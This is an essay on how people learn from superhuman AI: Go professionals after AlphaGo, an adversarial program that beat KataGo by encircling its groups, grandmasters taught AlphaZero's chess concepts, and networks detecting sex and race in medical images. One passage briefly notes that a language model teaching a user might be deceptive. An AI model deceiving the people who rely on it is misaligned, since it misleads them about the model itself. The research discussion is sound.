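*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured how professional play changed after superhuman Go programs appeared. It covered 5.8 million moves, all from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move KataGo would have chosen. The score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so a move that left the player with a 52 per cent chance when KataGo's choice offered 55 per cent would score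 97.

The scores changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared. Players also began to depart from earlier games sooner. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that made the sequence differ from every earlier game in their records. Before the engines arrived, these new moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves improved by 0.6 points and new moves by 1.1, which nearly closed the gap.

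Players might simply have memorised the engine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- About 40 per cent of the human moves matched KataGo's choice. When the researchers removed these, the remaining moves still showed the improvement.
- Play also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99 per cent of games had left all known sequences by move 21.
- Players responded better even just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised sequence would no longer help.

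These tests show that the professionals learned something they could apply to new positions, though they may also have memorised much. The study used KataGo to judge moves, so a player who had picked up one of KataGo's mistakes would also have scored better. It had no comparison group of players without access to engines, although such a sudden change after decades of level scores is hard to explain otherwise. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Marc Lanctot, who worked on AlphaGo, credits the improvement to the creative moves of superhuman AI. Shin and colleagues leave open whether the new moves caused the improvement or merely came with it.

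Engines also seem to have made professionals more willing to leave several fights unresolved at once. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, tried to measure this. They added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how KataGo's forecast changed for each group and disputed area, and repeated this many times to see which parts of the board depended on each other. They combined these links into one number, called tension, which is high when a single move can affect many parts of the board.

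Tension in professional games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. The rise began after 2008, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause. Cerioli and colleagues note that the first fairly strong search programs appeared at about that time. Random moves produced the most tension for most of the game, so high tension alone is not a sign of skill. Professionals made more and more errors as fights accumulated in the middle of the game, while the engines' error rates seemed to stay low.

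Players have since put some of what they learned into words. Before AlphaGo, they studied long standard sequences for the corners, called joseki, and usually played them to the end. According to Morse, they learned from the engines that any sequence can be worth breaking off early if another part of the board matters more. He thinks top players now rely more on such principles and less on exact sequences. But he complains that weaker players have become far too sure of a move whenever it matches KataGo's choice. Learning from the same engines may also make players more alike. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024), a study of online chess, found that the variety of openings fell as players gained experience with AI feedback.

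### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, faced KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. He took a two-stone handicap in each game, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose the handicap himself because he thinks humans cannot beat AI in an even game.

He lost the first game. KataGo's second move approached a corner from an unusual distance. He reckoned the move was a mistake worth about one point, but it made a month of preparation useless and he never recovered. In the second game KataGo began one of the long joseki that have entered Go since AlphaGo. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board. He later cut a large white group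 in two, survived the fight that followed and won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points.

The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes the professional Park Jung-sang, who said that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. The result is impressive, but three games are too few to show how strong Shin Jinseo is against KataGo. A player who wins only one game in three would win at least two out of three about a quarter of the time. Shin said he could not be sure of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Morse adds that the organisers had turned down some of the features that make KataGo more aggressive in handicap games.

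Morse also thinks Shin Jinseo was better than KataGo at calculating moves and replies in all three games, but worse at judging the resulting positions. For example, Shin might see two quite different lines that each seemed to leave him seven to nine points ahead, and be unable to tell which was better. This is one teacher's impression, but if Morse is right, the engine's advantage lies mainly in its learned evaluation, which nobody can yet explain. Morse reports that David Wu recently found hexagonal symmetries in what KataGo learns, which is strange because a Go board is a square grid.

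### Encircled groups

A Go engine can judge positions better than any human and still misjudge some that a beginner would understand. An early hint of this came in AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol. Lee played a move to which AlphaGo had assigned a probability of one in ten thousand, and the program replied badly and lost.

In 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and other researchers searched for weaknesses more systematically by training a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. The program builds a small, safe group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and slowly fills the empty points next to it. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, and the program captures it. KataGo's search could not correct this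 mistake because it relied on the same faulty evaluator.

People could also learn the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the attacking program's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top engine without a computer's help. Other superhuman engines had the same weakness.

KataGo's developers responded by training it on positions of this kind. In 2024 a team that included Wang, Gleave and Pelrine published tests of three repairs: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some of the repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same encirclement. Morse says the most obvious versions are "sort of patched" and would no longer work. His impression as a player may well be right about a person trying the familiar trick, but it does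 not show that the engine would withstand a new attacker. He expects that many other weaknesses remain, and sees no reason why they should all be as easy for humans to understand.

The flaw went unnoticed for years because it had almost no effect on KataGo's results. An engine that wins 10,000 games in a row probably loses fewer than 3 in 10,000 against similar opponents, but that estimate doesn't apply to an opponent who looks for positions the others never reach. Kahneman and Klein's fire commander has a similar problem when he enters a skyscraper for the first time, but he can at least see that the building is unlike the ones he knows. KataGo gave no such warning, and its estimated chance of winning stayed excellent until shortly before it lost the ring. The attacking program found the flaw by playing KataGo repeatedly; nobody found it by reading the network. People could predict how the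 engine would respond to this strategy only after those games, whereas Filan had hoped they could do so without playing any.

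## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Go professionals learned from engines by studying their moves and working out the reasons for themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Oxford tried a more direct method with chess. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best grandmasters. The main account of this work is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025).

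Schut and colleagues write M for what machines know and H for what humans know. Most research on the inner workings of neural networks has dealt with the overlap between the two, because people tend to look for ideas they can already name. Schut and colleagues wanted to find the part of M outside H, and they give AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol as an example. Chess suited them because players have studied it for so long that H is fairly well documented, and because a player who has learned something useful should find better moves.

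### Human concepts inside the network

Some of the same researchers had already checked whether AlphaZero's network contains familiar chess concepts. It might well have lacked them, since it learned entirely by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested this with probes. A probe is a simple formula for predicting a fact about the position, such as whether the player to move is in check, from the activity in one layer of the network. The researchers fitted each probe to as many as 100,000 positions from human games and then tested it on new ones. If a probe predicts well, that layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

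The researchers probed AlphaZero for more than a hundred concepts, in every layer and at many stages of training. Many concepts were hard to detect until about 32,000 training steps out of a million. After that, the probes' accuracy rose quickly over the first ten or so layers and then usually levelled off. When the researchers predicted AlphaZero's evaluation from the numbers of pieces alone, the weights settled close to the values beginners learn for a pawn, a knight or a queen. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the program had first learned what the pieces are worth and later how to judge danger to the king, which fits the measurements.

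So a network can learn human concepts without human teachers. But a probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues used an automatic method to split the network's activity into recurring patterns. They could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers, and some of the unexplained ones might be ideas worth learning.

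### Looking for a concept that has no name

Fitting a probe requires labelled examples of a concept, which nobody can provide if the concept is unknown. Schut and colleagues instead took their examples from AlphaZero's tree search, which selects one line of play in any position and rejects others. They reasoned that if a concept explains the choice, some pattern in the network's activity should be stronger along the chosen line than along a rejected one.

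They represent such an idea by a concept vector, a direction in the network's internal activity. In practice this is a list of weights, one for each number in a layer, and the largest layers have 16,384 numbers. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The researchers look for the vector v that solves

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t ≤ T

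Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity after t moves of the chosen line, z⁻ₜ is its activity after t moves of a rejected line, T is the length of the lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The concept's score must be at least as high on the chosen line as on the rejected line at every step. The researchers take the vector that meets this condition with the smallest ‖v‖₁, which usually leaves most of the weights at zero. They want few nonzero weights because they define a concept as a unit of knowledge that contains nothing irrelevant.

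A vector of zeros breaks no constraint but is useless because it scores both lines equally, so the problem has to include a minimum gap between the scores. Suppose the gap is 1 and a layer has only three numbers. After one move, the activity on the chosen line exceeds that on the rejected line by (2, 0, −1), and after two moves by (4, 1, −3). The vector with the smallest sum of absolute values that meets the minimum is then (0.5, 0, 0), which gives gaps of 1 and 2. The second and third numbers get no weight because the first is enough to tell the lines apart.

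Many vectors can fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers add rejected lines that branch off at later moves. They ignore pairs in which the search rated both lines about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. For plans that prevent something, they reverse the inequality, because the score should be lower on the chosen line.

To find advanced ideas, the researchers began with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. At that gap, the stronger version would score about 61 per cent against the weaker. The researchers also chose layers of the network where AlphaZero's games produced more varied activity than grandmasters' games. In one layer, activity from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, against 7,857 for human games. The positions themselves were no more varied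 (728 directions against 730), so the difference arose inside the network. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, though not necessarily something useful to know.

### Keeping the teachable and the new

Many vectors found in this way represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. The researchers first removed those they could not teach to a weaker network. For each vector, they collected positions in which it separated the chosen line from a rejected one, and called these the concept's prototypes. The weaker network, or student, was the latest version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the others.

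For the concepts the researchers kept, the student needed only fifty passes through a small set of prototypes to reach a level that had taken AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training steps of self-play. A student that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less. But the student that trained on prototypes also got better at random positions, so part of the benefit was general, and the prototypes may simply have been better training examples than average.

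This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors, but that figure does not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. Schut and colleagues link it to their rule for choosing the student, so a different rule might have kept many more vectors, and some of the rejected ones may never have represented a real idea.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions of activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the vectors that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 vectors, 24 would pass the first filter and about 17 would pass both.

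The novelty filter compares games, so it may count an idea as new even if grandmasters already understand it. The idea may seldom come up in human play, perhaps because opponents avoid the positions that call for it. Schut and colleagues admit that novelty is partly subjective, because almost any new chess idea is related to an older, more general one.

### The test on four grandmasters

The four players were all among the top 0.004 per cent of ranked players in the world and had held world championship titles. Three of them worked on three concepts each and the fourth on four, and no two players had the same set. The test had three phases:

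1. The grandmaster tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. The grandmaster tried new puzzles on the same concepts, again four for each.

Nobody told the players which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts to them. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases.

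| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | 2 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | 1 |

The 2025 paper gives the last score as 7 out of 15, but the gain of 6 percentage points printed beside it fits 7 out of 16. Either way, the four players together solved 13 puzzles before the lesson and 24 after it. The impressive-looking percentages reflect a gain of only 11 puzzles, almost half of it from one player who had solved none before the lesson.

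### Two moves that a grandmaster missed

One grandmaster solved none of four puzzles on one concept before the lesson and two of four after it. In one of the missed puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5, which encourages Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has used an extra move, and the position is the same as after the grandmaster's choice except that Black's pawn is on h6.

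This pawn makes a queen sacrifice possible. After some exchanges in the centre, a black knight moves to g4 and a bishop attacks White's queen. White takes the knight with a pawn, Black's bishop takes the queen, and White takes the bishop. By the usual piece values, White has given up nine points for six. But the pawn on h6 has weakened the shelter around Black's king, and AlphaZero evaluates the position as better for White. Without that pawn, White would have a lost position.

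The other puzzle was meant to show the same concept. AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to d2 to prepare a push of a pawn in front of White's king, where players normally leave pawns unmoved. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained that the queen move also keeps a black knight out of e4 and protects a pawn on f4, but called the pawn push "not natural".

Each move is easy to justify on its own. A strong player can follow the lines on a board, and one sentence is enough to explain the role of the pawn on h6. It is much harder to say what the two moves have in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own position and prevent the opponent's plans, but they concede that the link between the examples isn't obvious. They summarise another concept as "roughly" moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In their example,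 White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened king and most players would attack at once, but AlphaZero withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side. Like Ryle's pupil with his list of maxims, a player who memorised the summary would not know when to apply it.

The grandmasters learned from examples, much as chick sexers do. But nobody has written an instruction sheet for AlphaZero's concepts like the one Biederman and Shiffrar gave their novices.

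### What the scores can show

The test had no control group to show whether the lesson helped. Other grandmasters could have solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson, or studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions between the two sets. The researchers ran the second kind of comparison with the student network but not with people. It would have been useful because the puzzles share the theme that the natural move is wrong, and a player could pick that up without learning any particular concept. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen strange solutions may only be looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level always look for moves that are not obvious. That may be true, but the grandmaster who scored 0 out of 12 had presumably been looking for such moves too.

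The puzzles before and after the lesson were also different. They were divided at random, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily have been harder by chance. Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed level on three and did worse on two. If the lesson had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, at least eight of ten changes would be gains in about one in 18 studies. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since eight gains, three ties and two losses with that average imply at least 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice 0.3, so the result probably isn't due to chance alone, but it is less certain than the paper suggests. Harder puzzles, overthinking or an idea that people find hard to learn could explain the five concepts without a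 gain, but four puzzles per phase are too few to tell which.

A third problem is that an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the paper, sets out a scoring scheme in which the right move with the wrong reasoning counted as a mistake. This guards against lucky guesses, but a grandmaster who found a different and equally good move would also have failed. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the resulting networks' replies in the Ruy Lopez, an opening where grandmasters consider two of Black's moves about equally good. Two of the networks gave one of these moves a probability of about 90 per cent, and the other two gave almost as much to the other move. These figures come from the policy network alone, and the search might have evened them out. Still,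 some of the grandmasters' improvement may consist of learning which of several good moves one program tends to choose.

The researchers also showed the grandmasters only concepts that had passed a test of teachability, so the results don't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. They chose world-class players because such players could probably learn more from moves alone than anyone else could, and they describe the study as a proof of concept. It gives moderate evidence that a few people at the top of a field can learn something from ideas extracted from a superhuman system. It does not show that a weaker checker could use these ideas to decide whether a particular move is right.

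### Do concepts become alien above human level?

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger (writing as evhub, 2019) gives his own interpretation of the views of Olah, who pioneered research on the internal features of neural networks. In this account, Olah conjectures that networks become easier to understand as they approach human skill, because they start to use the same concepts as people, and that once they pass human level, they develop better concepts that look increasingly alien to us.

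If the conjecture is right, methods for understanding networks could work well on today's systems and then fail on the ones that most need checking. Testing it would mean probing a series of systems of rising strength, from weaker than the best humans to stronger. The closest existing evidence is McGrath and colleagues' record of AlphaZero during training. It fits the conjecture for two concepts, threats and the value of the pieces, which they measured with formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. As AlphaZero improved, the formulas' results at first became easier to predict from its internal activity, then harder to predict from activity in the later layers. But many other human concepts stayed detectable to the end of training. The decline could also mean only that AlphaZero replaced a crude formula for threats with a more accurate one that a human could still recognise.

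In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a different kind of chess program, a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without tree search. They probed it for six concepts that experts had labelled, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to drive away. Their best probe detected the concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would achieve roughly 50 per cent. They conclude that AI systems develop "increasingly alien intelligence" as they optimise for performance.

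Their measurements do not support such a broad claim, because they compared layers of one network rather than networks of different strengths. Early layers describe the position and late layers must select a move, so a network may well stop carrying information about the centre once it has used it. This would happen even in a network whose reasoning was exactly like a human's. The program's rating of about 2750 is also below that of the best human players, so its results could not show what happens above human level.

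Lomasov and colleagues also tested Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse there, and the researchers take this as a sign that the network had memorised patterns rather than understood principles. They put the drop at 10 to 20 per cent, but for their best method it ranged from 4 to 11 percentage points. A drop of this size may mean that the concepts take a somewhat different form in unfamiliar positions, which would affect the probe as well as the network.

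The grandmasters do not seem to have found AlphaZero's ideas wholly alien. They called moves "clever" and "something new", but could explain many of them in ordinary chess terms. Schut and colleagues think that AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in when it applies an idea. For instance, it puts less weight on counting pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. But the grandmasters saw only ideas that had passed the teachability filter, and any idea too strange for anyone to follow would more likely be among those the filter removed.

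### New words and models that teach

Schut and colleagues avoided the problem of language by letting the grandmasters learn from puzzles. They note that describing a new concept in existing words will always make it sound like an old one, and that a truly novel concept may need a new term. Been Kim, a co-author, has since developed this idea for language models in a 2025 position paper with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos. They argued that people and machines divide up the world differently and should create new words for concepts that only one side has.

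They tried this on a small scale by adding an invented word to a language model's vocabulary. They left the model's existing weights unchanged and trained only the list of numbers that represents the new word, using examples of the behaviour it was supposed to name. A user could then put the word in a request to control the length of the answer, and another such word produced more varied answers. In a follow-up later that year, Hewitt, Kim and colleagues asked models to describe in plain English what the new words meant. They checked each description by putting it in a request in place of the word and seeing whether the model behaved the same way. It often did, but some descriptions contained words that had the right effect on the model yet seemed unrelated to a human reader, so a description can pass this check without teaching a person anything.

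All of these tests used concepts that the researchers already understood, such as flattery or the length of a text, so nobody learned a concept that only the machine had. A coach and a student could use a new word to refer to one of AlphaZero's concepts, but they would still have to learn its meaning from examples, as chick sexers might from a labelled album of rare chicks.

In 2025, Kim and a different group of co-authors proposed that language models should act as teachers, learning what a user already knows over a long conversation and adapting their explanations to suit. Schut and colleagues had wanted something similar for AlphaZero. A fixed line of moves does not show a grandmaster what was wrong with the move he preferred, so they suggested letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's reply, as Nate Morse already does with KataGo. Kim's group argued for their proposal but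 did not test it, and they noted that such teaching would be hard to evaluate because each user's questions change the lesson. They also accepted that it gives up completeness and is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions where the model might be deceptive, since the user would be learning about the model from the model itself.

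## Medical images that software reads and doctors cannot

The grandmasters could usually see the point of AlphaZero's moves once they saw the lines. In medicine, networks have detected signals that specialists cannot see, even in the kinds of images they examine every day. Researchers have studied two of these most closely, a patient's sex in photographs of the retina and a patient's race in X-rays. Both are easy to study because the patients' sex and race are on record. Clinics don't need software to identify either, since they can ask the patient, but a network that can detect race might use it when making a diagnosis.

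### Sex in the retina

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The picture shows blood vessels, the fovea (which gives sharp central vision) and the optic disc (a bright patch where the nerve leaves the eye). Doctors knew of no feature in it that indicated the patient's sex. They had no reason to guess, so they never got the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for sound intuition.

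In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that a network trained on about 1.8 million photographs could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97. The AUC is the chance that the network gives a higher "male" score to a randomly chosen man's eye than to a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect network would score 1.

Other networks have been less accurate but still better than chance, and their performance has depended on the images. One by Edward Korot and colleagues had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5 per cent of eyes correctly, but *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports that its accuracy fell to 78.6 per cent on photographs from elsewhere. The network in Munk, Kurmann and colleagues' *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (2021) had an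 AUC of 0.80 with a mixed group of clinic patients.

In 2023 Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tried to find out what the signal was and teach it to people (*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*). They first trained their own network on photographs of healthy eyes. They had only 4,746 images for training and testing, and the network's AUC was 0.66 on one test set and 0.73 on another. They then used the network to make two kinds of picture. One marked the areas that seemed to affect its answer. The other was a photograph altered until the network rated it as more male or more female. The "male" versions tended to gain thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

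The researchers treated these pictures only as a source of ideas. They wrote down 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that men's retinas have more vessel branches, and tested them on 100 new photographs. Nine held up, and five of those held up again on another 400 photographs. In men, the vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length, and they covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. Men's retinas were also darker around the optic disc.

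In the first test, men's optic discs were larger by 0.71 standard deviations, but in the second the difference shrank to 0.12 and was no longer significant. Two of the five differences that held up in the second test did so only narrowly. The 500 photographs came from 367 patients, some of whom contributed both eyes, so the results are somewhat less certain than if each photograph had come from a different person.

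Finally, 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images looked at 100 pairs of photographs and picked the man's eye in each. They then had about 15 minutes of training, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback, and took the test again. The ophthalmologists improved from 51.6 to 65.9 per cent correct and the others from 52.0 to 66.2 per cent, so years of looking at retinas gave the doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing, where novices also learned quickly once someone pointed out the feature to look for.

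They also note that people did about as well as the network, and think these people may have learned everything the researchers got out of it. This is doubtful, because the measured differences between men's and women's eyes are small. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the best single feature, the number of branching points, would identify the man's eye in about 58 per cent of pairs. All five features together would reach about 65 per cent if they were independent, but they are not, because a vessel tree with more branches also has more branching points. So people who scored 66 per cent had probably learned something else as well, perhaps from the practice pairs, unless the test pairs happened to differ more than usual. A group that practised on the pairs without seeing the presentation would have helped to settle this.

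The study also did not test whether the network relies on the five features. It showed that men's and women's eyes differ in these ways on average, which is useful to know whether or not the network uses those differences. The network was also weak. An AUC is a success rate on pairs, so the scores can be compared directly. Poplin's network would pick the man's eye in about 97 pairs out of 100, and the trained ophthalmologists would in 66. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.78 in young adults for a formula that combines known features, such as the angles of the vessels and the shape of the optic disc. That is well below the score of Poplin's network, so much of what the best networks detect has still not been described.

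### Race in X-rays

Most radiologists believe that nobody can tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. They also did well on images from hospitals that had supplied none of their training data.

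This is odd, because race is largely a social category. Gichoya and colleagues point out that there is more genetic variation within races than between them. They tested several ordinary explanations, such as differences in build or disease rates, by checking how well each predicted race without the image.

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Body-mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |
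| Recorded diseases | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Mammogram | 0.78 to 0.81 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |

They then altered the chest X-rays to see what would stop the networks from predicting race. Clipping the brightest parts, where dense bone shows up, made little difference, though some bone may have remained. In most cases the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with the whole. When the researchers filtered out everything except fine detail, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that they were looking at an X-ray, but the networks still predicted race well. The networks did slightly better than chance even with images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels.

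These tests rule out each simple explanation as the whole answer, but not a combination of many weak clues, as Gichoya and colleagues accept. Disease could still be a partial cause, because a network they trained on images with an equal mix of diseases had an AUC of only 0.75. However, balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain the drop instead.

Later work suggests that part of the signal comes from how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite a 2024 study by Lotter which found that technical settings, including the view, contribute a great deal. The beam in a chest X-ray usually passes from back to front, but staff often take it from front to back if the patient is too ill to stand. If patients of one race arrive by ambulance more often,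 the view alone is a clue to race. Lotter's finding casts doubt on a presumption that Gichoya and colleagues made when they argued against this kind of explanation. They had reasoned that, in two of their datasets, all patients went through the same process in the same places, "presumably independently of race".

Results from heart ultrasound are similar. According to *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos at more than one institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The networks seemed to predict race by detecting other characteristics that tend to differ between racial groups in large populations. This does not establish how networks predict race from X-rays, where the predictions did carry over between hospitals.

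### From a hidden signal to a wrong diagnosis

A network's ability to detect race could harm patients. Suppose that 20 per cent of patients in each of two groups have a disease, but that doctors in the past missed a quarter of the cases in one group, so the records show only 15 per cent. A network trained on those records is given two X-rays, one from each group, with the same shadow, which is four times as common in patients recorded as ill as in those recorded as healthy. If the network can detect the group, it should give the patient from the accurately diagnosed group a 50 per cent chance of disease and the patient from the underdiagnosed group 41 per cent. A hospital that follows up everyone above 45 per cent would send the second patient home, and a radiologist comparing the two X-rays would see no reason for the difference.

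Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues looked for errors of this kind in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021). They define underdiagnosis as wrongly calling a patient healthy, which is especially harmful because the patient then gets no treatment. As Gichoya and colleagues summarise the result, the networks would wrongly call more Black and female patients healthy than White and male ones.

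It is less clear that detecting race causes these errors. Gichoya and colleagues write that networks "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes, but they did not test this and say their study established no new disparities. Sutariya and Petersen describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues in which such disparities tended to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. Glocker's group also found about as much information about race in networks trained to diagnose a single disease as in one trained only on everyday photographs. If diagnostic training had taught the networks to rely on race, one would expect them to contain more of this information than the photograph network.

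In a similar check, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays and then fitted a probe for race, like the probes for chess concepts in AlphaZero. The probe's AUC was 0.64, far below what networks achieve when trained to find race, and 0.62 on images from another hospital system. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the 0.62 to 0.59 and barely affected the diagnoses, so the researchers recommend it. But cropping is at best a small improvement, because it left the 0.64 unchanged and narrowed the gap in diagnostic accuracy between races only on the outside images.

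Larger, general-purpose networks may be more of a concern. Glocker's group found bigger differences between racial groups in a foundation model, which is trained on a broad collection of images so that others can adapt it to particular tasks. *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA, describes a comparison on 127,118 X-rays. It reports that the features such a model uses to detect disease differed significantly between Asian and Black patients, and between men and women.

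Hospitals already have a lot of software that reads medical images. MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that the US regulator had approved 882 AI-enabled devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology.

### Maps of what mattered

A doctor who wants to know what a network is using in an image will often get a saliency map, a coloured overlay marking the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the network's output f would change if pixel i became slightly brighter, which is the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ, and colours the pixels with the steepest slopes. Other methods assign each pixel a share of the output.

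*Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare*, a 2026 review, finds that saliency maps and other methods that explain a network after the fact dominate in clinical AI. Another 2026 review, *AI-driven multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, recommends saliency maps for checking that a network uses plausible structures such as blood vessels rather than flaws in the image.

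Even an accurate map shows only where to look. For sex, Poplin's group's maps highlighted the optic disc in 78 per cent of samples and the blood vessels in 71 per cent, but they did not show how a man's optic disc differs from a woman's. For race, the maps did not consistently highlight any region. When Gichoya and colleagues covered up the marked regions, the networks did worse but still had an AUC of at least 0.67.

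The maps may not be accurate either. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023), the Google DeepMind researcher who worked on AlphaZero's concepts, described an experiment from 2018. She and her colleagues made saliency maps from a trained network, then replaced its weights with random numbers, which made its answers meaningless, and made the maps again. The two sets looked almost the same. She swapped a pair in front of the audience and pointed out that nobody had noticed. A likely reason is that many maps mostly trace the outlines in a picture, which are there whatever the network has learned. A map that highlights the blood vessels could therefore reassure a doctor about a network that doesn't use them.

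Her group later proved that, in the worst case, methods that meet two reasonable-sounding conditions are no better than guessing at whether a small change to a pixel would change the network's output. The first condition is that the credit given to all the pixels must add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for a reference image, such as a black one. The second is that the map for the sum of two networks must be the sum of their maps.

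This can happen with a single pixel. Suppose its brightness x runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the network's output is 4x(1 − x). The output is 0 for both a white pixel and a black one, so the method has to give the white pixel no credit. A doctor would conclude that the pixel doesn't matter, but darkening it slightly, from 1 to 0.9, raises the output from 0 to 0.36.

Tests on real networks and ordinary photographs also gave results close to guessing. Some methods did well on simpler models, but no one could tell beforehand which methods would. Kim suggests that people with a precise question should answer it directly, for example by changing the input many times and recording how the output responds. She still thinks saliency maps can help generate ideas when little is at stake. Delavari and colleagues used them that way, and nine of their 14 ideas failed one of the two tests.

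### Tested effects or readable models

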